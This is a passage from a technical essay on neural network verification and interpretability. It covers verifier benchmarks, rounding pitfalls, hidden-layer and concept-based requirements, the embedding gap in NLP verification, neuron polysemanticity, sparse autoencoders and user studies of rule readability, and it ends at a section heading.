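α,β-CROWN solved 160 of 200 tasks on the classifiers for 100 kinds of object. The designers had removed the rules that simple bounds could prove, so the success rate on ordinary images would be higher.

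Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Before the competition, its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness rules for these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per rule. It timed out on 5% of the rules overall and on 14% for the worst network. The competition used 60 rules chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool solved 38. Training for robustness also lowers accuracy. The two classifiers trained to withstand the largest changes were only about 57% accurate on unaltered images.

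Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are still hard to verify. The two transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads each, and their designers replaced one standard component with another to make verification easier. They classify small photographs with about 60% accuracy, and the rules let each pixel value change by only 1/255 of its range.

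*NNV3*, by Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), presents a tool that extends verification to video classifiers and networks that operate on graphs. It can also prove that an output stays the same when the weights change slightly. In one experiment, the weights in one layer of a digit network could change by about as much as the rounding error from storing them in 8 bits. The tool proved that the predicted class stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. This is relevant to hidden-layer rules because they depend on one exact set of weights, but the experiment doesn't show that a rule about hidden neurons would still hold.

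### How far to trust a proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for a claim that no counterexample exists. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool accounts for 955 of these cases, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Others had between 1 and 94, and α,β-CROWN had one. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require verifiers to produce proofs that another program could check.

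Rounding is another reason for caution, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give the example of the activation function x / (1 + |x|), which always increases with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 when x is about three millionths larger.

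One remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no usable answer for the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some tools built for neural networks do account for rounding. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say its results are sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

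The competition organisers also allow for rounding when they check counterexamples. If the network's output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool that reports a proof.

Rounding can also affect whether an input follows the activation pattern in a hidden-layer rule. A neuron whose exact sum is zero is off, but a tiny rounding error could make the sum positive and switch the neuron on. The same input could then follow a pattern on one computer and not on another. A rule that keeps a small gap around zero, for example by requiring a neuron to exceed 0.001, would be less sensitive to rounding but would cover slightly fewer inputs.

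### Hidden-layer rules without a proof

Most mined rules have never been checked with a verifier. Gopinath and colleagues list 25 patterns that decision trees found for the ACAS Xu network, but they describe a proof for only one. Reluplex could not handle the type of network they used as a digit classifier, so they tested the patterns they used to skip its layers on 5,000 images instead of proving them. The patterns that Geng and colleagues mined from VGG-19 have not been proved either. The proofs described so far all concern on/off states or limits on single neurons, so conditions on a direction in activation space, including concept vectors, have yet to be verified.

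The gap is widest for large transformers. Prophecy's rules for CLIP use a layer that produces 263,168 values per image, more than three times the number of parameters in either of the competition's transformers. Even a perfect verifier could not prove the CLIP rule for correct classification, because the rule was wrong on a third of the test images it applied to, and each of those images is a counterexample.

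For rules that hold up better on test data, a statistical guarantee may be more realistic than a proof. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues suggested requiring the postcondition to hold with at least a chosen probability among inputs that follow the pattern. Tumlin and colleagues include a sampling mode for networks too large for exact analysis. The time sampling takes depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so it can be used where splitting on neurons is impractical. But as with anchors, the guarantee depends on where the samples come from, and it allows rare failures that a proof would rule out.

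## Whether a rule read off a network can state a requirement

A verifier can prove that a network follows a rule, but someone still has to decide whether the network ought to follow it. Engineers could state the requirements for ACAS Xu in terms of distances and angles. For a car that must brake for pedestrians, they would have to say which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to do that. Some researchers therefore propose stating such requirements over the values a network computes in its hidden layers.

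### The argument for hidden-layer requirements

The argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels.
2. A well-trained network has learned features that track pedestrians, so its hidden neurons behave alike whenever one is in view.
3. Requirements about pedestrians should therefore be stated over those neurons.

The first step is hard to dispute. Bollig made the same point using pictures of dogs, and *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes it using the example of a car that has to slow down at stop signs.

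The second step depends on the network. Most images of a given handwritten digit share an activation pattern, but on CIFAR-10 Geng and colleagues found no pattern shared by all the photographs in a class. Training also does nothing to preserve information that the network's output doesn't need.

The third step is the most doubtful, because a feature that tracks pedestrians in the training images may track something else on the road.

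### The circularity objection

A pattern mined from a network's neurons describes what the network does, so the network can hardly fail a requirement taken from that pattern. Proving the pattern shows only that the network assigns any data the pattern covers to the corresponding class. Geng and colleagues make a stronger claim in their 2024 paper, writing that such data "provably belongs to the corresponding class".

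The earlier paper by Geng and colleagues calls the proved pattern for the digit 1 a "candidate machine-checkable definition" of that digit. It also shows a test image that fits the pattern but that people had labelled as a 7. The paper's counts include no such image for the proved pattern, so the example may come from a different setting. Geng and colleagues blame the dataset, because images like this one look mislabelled to people too. They may well be right, but a person had to look at the image to reach that view.

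They also proved that, at δ = 0.99, no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. This is a useful consistency check, but it can't show that the network classifies digits correctly. Swapping the network's outputs for 1 and 7 would leave every hidden neuron unchanged, so the check would still succeed.

The reasoning isn't completely circular, because the program mines each pattern from images that people have labelled. But the network learned from the same labels, so if a wrong cue happens to match them throughout the dataset, both the network and the pattern can depend on it.

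Suppose every pedestrian in a dataset is on a zebra crossing, and every crossing has a pedestrian on it. Let p be 1 if a pedestrian is in view, and s be 1 if a crossing is. The network has one hidden neuron, h = max(0, s − 0.5), and outputs "pedestrian" when h is positive.

| Scene | p | s | h | Output | In the dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a crossing | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Pedestrian | Yes |
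| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | No pedestrian | Yes |
| Empty crossing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Pedestrian | No |
| Pedestrian on a plain road | 1 | 0 | 0 | No pedestrian | No |

The rule "if h is on, then the output is 'pedestrian'" is true for every input and covers every pedestrian in the dataset. Held-out images from the same source would confirm it. But h is also on at an empty crossing, so the rule guarantees a false alarm there. The rule doesn't apply to a pedestrian on a plain road, where h is off and the car would fail to brake. A better verifier wouldn't help, because the rule is already proved. Finding the fault requires evidence about pedestrians from outside this network and its dataset.

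### A classifier on the late layers

One way to bring in such evidence is to have people label images for the property that the requirement mentions. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, did this for a network from Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next point and direction for a car to follow. One requirement was that the network should never suggest steering far left when the road bends right. Their method works as follows:

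1. People label the training images according to whether the road bends right.
2. The team trains a small classifier to predict these labels from the neuron values in one of the network's last layers. It has to be right on every training image.
3. A verifier looks for values in that layer for which the classifier reports a right-hand bend and the network's remaining layers steer far left.

The verifier analyses only the classifier and the last few layers, which makes the method feasible for very large networks. As in Prophecy's proofs, it searches only the range of values each neuron took on the training images. These ranges were often too loose, so in some cases the team also limited the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof holds only while the values stay within these limits, so a program has to check the values as the car drives.

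Cheng and colleagues used this method to prove the requirement about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspect the network itself is the reason. All the data came from one stretch of a German motorway, in different weather and lanes.

This proof assumes that if the added classifier makes no mistakes on the training images, it will make none on any other image. If that is false, Cheng and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it. This probability can be misleading when the property is rare. If 1% of images show such a bend and the classifier misses half of them, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee has a probability of 99.5%, even though the proof leaves out half of the bends. The share of bends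 that the classifier misses would be much more useful.

The classifier can also use only the information that the network has kept, which in the crossing example is h. A classifier trained on the original dataset would treat "h on" as "pedestrian" and be right on every training image, and the verifier would then prove that the network detects all pedestrians. But if someone adds a labelled image of a pedestrian on a plain road, this scene and the empty road both give h = 0, so no classifier can be right on every image, and the failure to train one would reveal the problem.

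The Audi network gave a similar result. A classifier the team trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the late layers had discarded this information because the output didn't need it. If so, the network's steering does not depend on whether there is a car alongside, and nobody can state a requirement about such cars over the neurons in those layers.

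### A second network inside the rule

Xie and colleagues avoid relying on the tested network's neurons by writing a second network into the rule. For the stop-sign requirement, they would train a network g whose only task is to say whether an image contains a stop sign. The requirement for the driving network f is then:

*If g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".*

The verifier gives both networks the same image and looks for an image that g accepts but for which f doesn't slow down. It extends Marabou, which Prophecy also uses, to handle several networks at once.

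The requirement is therefore only as good as g. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to share a mistake. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks. In the crossing example, a g trained on pedestrians in many settings would accept the pedestrian on a plain road, and the verifier could return that scene as a counterexample. A g trained on the original dataset might also respond to crossings, so f could pass verification.

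Their experiments tested a simpler requirement, that f should assign an image to a class whenever g detects that class. They trained five pairs of networks for each of ten digits and ten German traffic signs. On the digits, the verifier found counterexamples in every case except one, which timed out. On the traffic signs, it proved the requirement for every pair.

Both results are hard to interpret. A counterexample shows that f and g disagree, but either could be wrong, and if the image is only noise there may be no right answer. The traffic-sign proofs are surprising because they cover all images, including noise. Xie and colleagues believe the proofs succeeded because the images have a low resolution, 16 by 16 pixels. Another possible explanation is that g accepts very few images. If g accepted none, the requirement would be true for any f, because it would never apply. The paper doesn't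 report how accurate the second networks were or how many images they accepted, so these proofs are weak evidence that f recognises traffic signs. The networks were also tiny, with 36 hidden neurons in f and 15 in g.

A second network can also keep noise out of a requirement. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues required a digit classifier to be confident in its answers, but only on images that an autoencoder reproduces closely. The counterexamples they show are much more meaningful with this restriction than without it, when they couldn't find any that looked close to the original dataset. But the autoencoder may also badly reproduce an unusual real image, such as one of a pedestrian in a carnival costume, and the requirement would then not apply to that image.

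### Requirements in terms of concepts

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) lets people write requirements in words. For example, if a network outputs "truck", wheels should be more strongly present in the image than ears.

The meaning of "wheels" comes from CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors. An image and a caption that fits it have vectors that point in similar directions. The concept vector for wheels is the average of the vectors of several captions that mention wheels. The strength of the concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the concept vector.

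A proof that included CLIP's image encoder would take too much computation. The method instead uses a learned linear map from the last hidden layer of the network under test, an image classifier called ResNet18, to CLIP's vectors. The classifier has only one linear layer after that, so checking a requirement involves solving linear inequalities, which took at most a few seconds.

The requirements came from human annotations of a dataset with ten classes and 18 attributes. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Six attributes, including wheels and metallic, were relevant to trucks. Requiring each of these six to be stronger than each of the other twelve gave 72 requirements.

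Here people have to trust both CLIP's concept vectors and the linear map. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to this way of measuring concepts. The map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. The researchers also checked how often images of a class met that class's requirements. The rates for trucks were consistently high, except for requirements involving the attribute "text".

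One example from Mangal and colleagues shows how the circularity can return. The classifier labelled a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified the same image correctly. But when the team mapped the classifier's hidden values into CLIP's space, the nearest class was again "ship". In another case, the classifier labelled a ship as a frog, and the nearest class after mapping was also "frog". Mangal and colleagues present these cases as evidence that the map is imperfect. The cases also suggest a deeper problem, that concept strengths calculated from a network's own neurons can repeat the network's mistakes. In the crossing example, the strength of "pedestrian" would depend only on h, so it would be high for an empty crossing.

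The choice of requirements added to the problem. The team tried to verify only requirements that already held for over 95% of the training images, because it considered these more likely to be meaningful. A requirement can fail often either because the concept vector is poor or because the network is at fault, and this filter excludes both cases from verification.

Even the remaining requirements were hard to prove. The team checked them over boxes of hidden-layer values, either one box for a whole class or smaller boxes built from activation patterns. Violations were smaller in the smaller boxes, and different boxes violated different requirements. Three boxes satisfied every requirement, but each contained only one point. For now, the method seems more useful for measuring how badly a network violates a requirement than for proving that it never does.

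### Sentences and the embedding gap

Proofs about text, such as those in the safeNLP benchmark, cover regions of vectors rather than sentences. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the mismatch between these regions and the meanings of sentences the "embedding gap". Because of this gap, a proof that covers infinitely many vectors can cover hardly any sentences.

One of their requirements comes from proposed laws that would require a chatbot to say it isn't human when a user asks. They used 3,400 questions that should trigger this disclosure, including 680 ambiguous ones that they counted as a precaution. A second dataset had 989 medical questions, which a chatbot might need to recognise to avoid giving medical advice. As in safeNLP, a language model (the encoder) turned each question into a vector, and a small network classified the vector.

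The team placed a region around each question's vector and used a verifier called ERAN to try to prove that the network classifies every vector in the region correctly. They also generated rewordings of the questions and counted how many fell inside at least one region.

| Region around each question | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions proved | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
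|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| L-infinity ball, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest regions are easy to verify, but on the medical data they contain only 10 of 11,209 rewordings. Casadio and colleagues describe such results as "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Larger balls contain many more rewordings, but ERAN could verify hardly any of these balls.

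The first part of their remedy is to use boxes around rewordings, as safeNLP does. A program generates the rewordings by adding typos to each question, changing words or rephrasing the whole sentence. For the robot questions, these boxes contain more rewordings than balls of about the same volume. For the medical questions, the boxes contain practically the same number of rewordings as the balls, even though they are about 200 times larger on average. However, ERAN could verify ten times as many boxes as balls.

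In the second part, a program searches each box during training for the vector that the network handles worst and trains the network to classify it correctly. The team measured the effect with Marabou, which can prove more of the boxes than ERAN. The share it proved rose from 12% to 45% for the robot questions and from 62% to 82% for the medical ones, while accuracy on test questions fell by about one percentage point. Adding rewordings to the training data instead did not help, and on the medical questions it lowered the share to 38%.

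The coverage figures include rewordings in boxes that the verifier couldn't prove, so the proofs cover a smaller share. If the proved boxes contain a proportional share of the rewordings, the proofs cover only between a fifth and a quarter of all the rewordings, even after training. For the robot questions, the rewordings were limited to typos and small changes to words, so a question phrased in a new way may well fall outside every box.

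A region can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrased sentence doesn't ask whether the chatbot is human. If its vector lies in a proved region, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it. The proof therefore depends on the encoder, and also on the rewording program if the region is a box around that program's output.

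### Which requirements belong at which level

Requirements are about things like sentences, aircraft and pedestrians, but a network's input is a list of numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that people must therefore be able to include in the requirement the function that turns these things into numbers. For example, if a developer replaces a chatbot's encoder, a proof about the old vectors no longer applies to the sentences they represented.

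The inputs to ACAS Xu are little more than rescaled distances, angles and speeds, so limits on those quantities should be stated over the inputs. Stating them over hidden neurons would only add the need to trust that the neurons represent those quantities correctly. The requirements that a loan decision should not depend on gender and that small changes to pixels should not change an image's label also belong at the input, because neither needs a definition of what an image shows.

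A requirement about pedestrians or bends in the road has to use learned features, either in the network itself or in a second network. Anyone relying on the requirement should first test those features on labelled images from other sources, including combinations missing from the training data. The most important result is how many real pedestrians or bends the features miss. They have to repeat the test whenever they retrain the network. If the network's layers don't contain the information, as may have happened with cars in adjacent lanes, the requirement needs a second network that takes the image itself as input.

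A mined pattern can still serve as a draft requirement that people test by looking for counterexamples. In the crossing example, one photograph of an empty crossing would be enough to reject it.

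## How well people understand each kind of rule

People have to understand a rule before they can decide whether a network should follow it. Researchers call a rule readable when it has few conditions, when its conditions use familiar terms, or when a reader can use it to predict what the network will do. A rule can be readable in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a rule that limits the brightness of 784 pixels uses familiar terms but has too many conditions for anyone to take in. A rule with five conditions on numbered neurons is short, but a person looking at a handwritten digit can't tell whether the digit meets any of them.

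In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) treat people's ability to predict a model's behaviour as the core question and measure it in three ways. Coverage is how often people think they can make a prediction, precision is how often they are right when they do, and effort is how much work it takes them. Coverage and precision here describe people's predictions rather than the rule itself. A rule that is right 99% of the time can still mislead people who misjudge which inputs it applies to.

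### Boxes and minimal assignments

An input rule taken from an activation pattern is a list of linear inequalities. For ACAS Xu, each inequality can mix a distance, two angles and two speeds in one weighted sum, which would mean little to a pilot. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues therefore looked for boxes inside the regions that such inequalities describe, because a box has separate limits for each reading. Experts on the system confirmed several of the resulting rules, including this one (with the angles converted to degrees):

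*If the distance is between 31,900 and 37,976 feet, the intruder's bearing is between 96° and 144°, its relative heading is −162°, the aircraft's own speed is between 414.3 and 506.86, and the intruder's speed is 300, then the advisory is "clear of conflict".*

Even a non-expert can see why this is sensible. The intruder is to one side and somewhat behind, flying in nearly the opposite direction, so the two aircraft are moving apart.

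Familiar terms also help readers correct mistakes. Another confirmed rule gives the advisory "strong left" when the intruder is 499 feet away. As printed, it requires the intruder's bearing to be at least −0.314 radians and at most −3.14, which is impossible. The limits are presumably reversed. If we swap them, the intruder is on the right, and turning left makes sense.

To find a box, the program sets a lower and an upper limit for each input so that the total width of the ranges is as large as possible. The whole box has to stay inside the region, so each inequality must hold even at the corner where it is hardest to satisfy. The program also includes as many of the rule's supporting inputs as it can.

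In the small network, the pattern "a on, b off" describes the region where x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The box with −0.5 < x1 ≤ 0.5 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ −0.5 has a total width of 1.5 and covers half of the region. But the program picks boxes by total width, so it would instead fix x2 at −1 and let x1 range from just above −1 to 1, for a total width of almost 2. This box contains both supporting inputs, (0, −1) and (1, −1), but it is a line with no area, so it covers almost none of the region. Picking by total width may also explain why the ACAS Xu rule above fixes two of its five readings at exact values.

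A box over an MNIST image has a lower and an upper limit for each of the 784 pixels. Gopinath and colleagues display the box as pictures, one with every pixel at its minimum, one with every pixel at its maximum, and others with values in between. Each picture is a new image that the rule covers. For a hidden-layer rule, they picked five of the input rules that it combines and drew two pictures for each. The pictures for a single input rule look alike, while those for a hidden-layer rule show the same digit in different handwriting.

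These pictures give a developer a rough idea of what a rule covers, but they don't show which limits matter. A developer can't tell from two grey images of a 3 whether the network would still output a 3 if a particular pixel were slightly brighter than its upper limit.

A minimal assignment is a shorter way to display a pattern. The program starts with one input that follows the pattern and applies the deletion method used for abductive explanations, except that the features it keeps must guarantee the pattern rather than just the output.

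This is how Gopinath and colleagues found the ACAS Xu rule that the advisory is "clear of conflict" at one particular distance and pair of angles, whatever the speeds. The experts said the rule was valid and new to them. It has three conditions, all in familiar terms, and anyone can use it to predict the advisory. But it explains only how one encounter satisfies a second-layer pattern that tens of thousands of the collected inputs satisfy. Starting from another of those inputs might show that different readings are irrelevant.

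### Do neurons have meanings?

In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues mined a rule with seven conditions to predict a digit classifier's mistakes. Two conditions are redundant because the decision tree tested two of the neurons twice. The other five require neuron 1 to be at most −1.73, neuron 2 to be at most 5.02, neuron 4 to be above 0.7, neuron 5 to be above −3.6 and neuron 7 to be at most 3.86. A program can check these conditions instantly, but people can't understand them until somebody works out what the neurons respond to.

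Researchers disagree about whether neurons have meanings that people can name. Most of the recent evidence comes from neurons in the MLP layers of language models. Each of these neurons multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running vector that the model passes from layer to layer.

Many neurons seem to fire on several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. One explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the concepts interfere with each other slightly. The network can tolerate this if few concepts are present at once.

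Three concepts and two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose the concepts add the following values to the neurons when they are present:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boats | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 is 1 if only cats are present, 0.5 if cats and one other concept are present, and at most 0 otherwise. The condition "neuron 1 is above 0.25" therefore detects cats unless all three concepts are present. Neuron 2 has no such meaning. It is 0.87 both for cars alone and for cars with cats, and 0 both for cats alone and when no concept is present. A weighted sum of both neurons can easily detect boats, but no threshold on neuron 1 can.

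Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. With two neurons and two concepts, one concept could raise both neurons' activations while the other raises the first neuron's and lowers the second's. The first neuron then responds to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the usual view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation in ways that depend on context. If that is right, the conditions in a rule over single neurons can't be interpreted one at a time, and they should be stated over directions in activation space instead.

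Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that this view is based on old models and weak tools. A well-known early example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things was one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of the early work, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than one kind of car, but did not start mixing unrelated things.

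The change since 2023 is just as large for language models. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. They estimate that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

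Whether a neuron has one job depends on how broadly a job is defined. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines of the same era. These topics are clearly related, so the neuron doesn't seem to be an arbitrary mixture. But a reader who sees the condition "the *Titanic* neuron is on" would not expect a passage about steam engines to satisfy it. Rules need a stricter standard than the audits use, because readers must be able to tell from a condition's name which inputs satisfy it.

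### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They interpret the added vector with the J-lens, a tool that shows which words a vector makes more likely. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the tool is made by nudging the residual stream at one layer and recording how the final layer moves, averaged over many prompts.

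Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic because the texts that activate it are unrelated, but its output has one simple function. An automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

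This result helps more with the "then" part of a rule than with the "if" part. We can predict that the model will lean towards "John" when the neuron is strongly active. But the condition on the neuron covers both password crackers and Gospels, so a reader can't work out from the neuron's output which texts satisfy it. The 1% figure also counts only concepts that a neuron adds at the same time, so the neuron could still add different concepts in different texts.

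Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support Cammarata's essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They group each neuron's firings by the role the neuron is playing, and find that most neurons have either a single role or one that matters far more than the rest, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top 3% or bottom 3% of their range of observed values. A rule over such a model should therefore use a high or low threshold rather than an on/off pattern.

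Each prediction may still depend on a huge number of neurons. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the parts of the model they tested, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed per token (a word or part of a word). In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with model size in the other three families of this type, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

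Even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, a rule covering everything that leads the largest Gemma 3 model to produce one word could need hundreds of thousands of conditions. A rule about one narrow behaviour should need far fewer. But the smallest pattern that Geng and colleagues found for the digit 0 still fixed 480 neurons, and naming all of them would not make the rule readable. These audits also do not cover the small aircraft and digit networks that verifiers handle best, so it is unclear whether the neurons in those networks have meanings at all.

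### Sparse autoencoder features

People who accept superposition usually replace neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the values h of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Each direction has a feature fᵢ, which measures how strongly it is present:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + bᵢ), with h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + a constant.

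Here wᵢ · h is a weighted sum of the neuron values, and d₁ to dₘ are the directions. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce h accurately while keeping most features at zero. There are usually many more features than neurons, so each concept can have its own feature even if the network uses the same neurons to represent several concepts.

The condition "feature i is on" means wᵢ · h > −bᵢ, a threshold on a direction in activation space. In the example with cats, cars and boats, a feature with weights 1 and 0 and a bias of −0.25 is on exactly when neuron 1 is above 0.25. A rule over features is therefore a hidden-layer rule about the original network, and whether it is true doesn't depend on how well the autoencoder reproduces h. But if the reproduction is poor, the features leave out part of what the network uses, and readers can't tell from the rule what is missing.

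Features also need names, and a plausible name can be misleading. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs. This happened because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. A sensible check would be to repeat the feature analysis on a randomly initialised copy of the network and see whether the names look just as convincing.

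The case for using features instead of neurons has weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so explaining what the model does takes no more neurons than features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by their descriptions and by what they add to the output. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that the descriptions are useful but not precise enough to replace a trained classifier.

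### How accurate are the descriptions?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly chose 300 neurons from those with the highest-scoring descriptions. For each description, they generated 20 words or phrases that fit it, put them in sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected text that made the neuron fire and checked whether the description covered it.

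On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fit its description, and the description covered 50% of the text on which the neuron fired. For example, the neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

These errors compound when a rule has several conditions. If each of five descriptions is right 64% of the time and the errors are independent, an input that fits all five will switch on all five neurons only about 11% of the time. For that figure to reach 90%, each description would have to be right about 98% of the time.

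The original scores did not reflect these errors because they came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including one, so a description that is wrong for one of its two years would nearly always get a perfect score.

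Newer descriptions are better, but part of the evidence has the same weakness. Tigges and colleagues gave their descriptions to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The comparison was with random text, which would rarely include near misses such as "2001". In a harder test, the model used the description to simulate the neuron's activation on each token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put in the simulated values, these repaired 73% of the repairable damage. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives several descriptions to a neuron that fires on several distinct patterns, and reports that they match its activations better than a single description does. But each extra pattern adds an "or" to any rule that uses the neuron.

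Even an accurate description can be too vague to use. Huang and colleagues cite "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether question marks are included. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest using a precise formal language instead, such as a programming language.

### Tests with people

People are bad at checking what rules written in precise languages allow. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) looked at 25 papers that claimed people can easily interpret specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except the people who made it.

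They then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a simple game of capture the flag. Each position came with a specification of what the blue team could do, written as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

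The average score was 45%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did much better on valid specifications than on those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. Someone checking a rule about a network could easily make the same mistake by thinking of a typical input that meets the condition and forgetting the unusual ones.

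Rewriting the formulas in English made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English versions. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right. In a follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), participants scored 65% on average. Active learning, with or without feedback, made no significant difference.

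The results for anchors are more encouraging. In a 2018 user study, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output on new cases. Those who saw anchors predicted more accurately and with less effort than those who saw no explanation or a linear one, which gives each feature a weight. To use an anchor, a person only has to check whether a new case meets a few conditions, whereas participants in the capture-the-flag study had to judge every plan that a specification allowed. That task is closer to deciding whether a rule is a safe requirement.

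None of these studies compares input rules with hidden-layer rules. A fair comparison would use one network and give some people input rules and others hidden-layer rules with a description of each neuron. Both groups would predict the network's output on new inputs, including some that almost satisfy a rule, and would judge a mixture of good and bad rules. For ACAS Xu, people would probably understand the input rules much better, because pilots and engineers already think in distances, angles and speeds. For images, the result is much harder to predict, since people can't use hundreds of pixel limits and may not be able to trust the neuron descriptions.

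## Translating hidden-layer rules into human terms

Grounding a rule over neurons means restating its conditions in terms of the inputs or of things that people can name. Most people need this step before they can use the rule. Grounding can be exact, because unfolding an activation pattern gives linear inequalities over the inputs, but the result can be long. Part of one ACAS Xu pattern unfolded into 3,600 separate rules. Most grounding methods accept some error in exchange for a shorter result.

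### Black-box and layer-by-layer extraction

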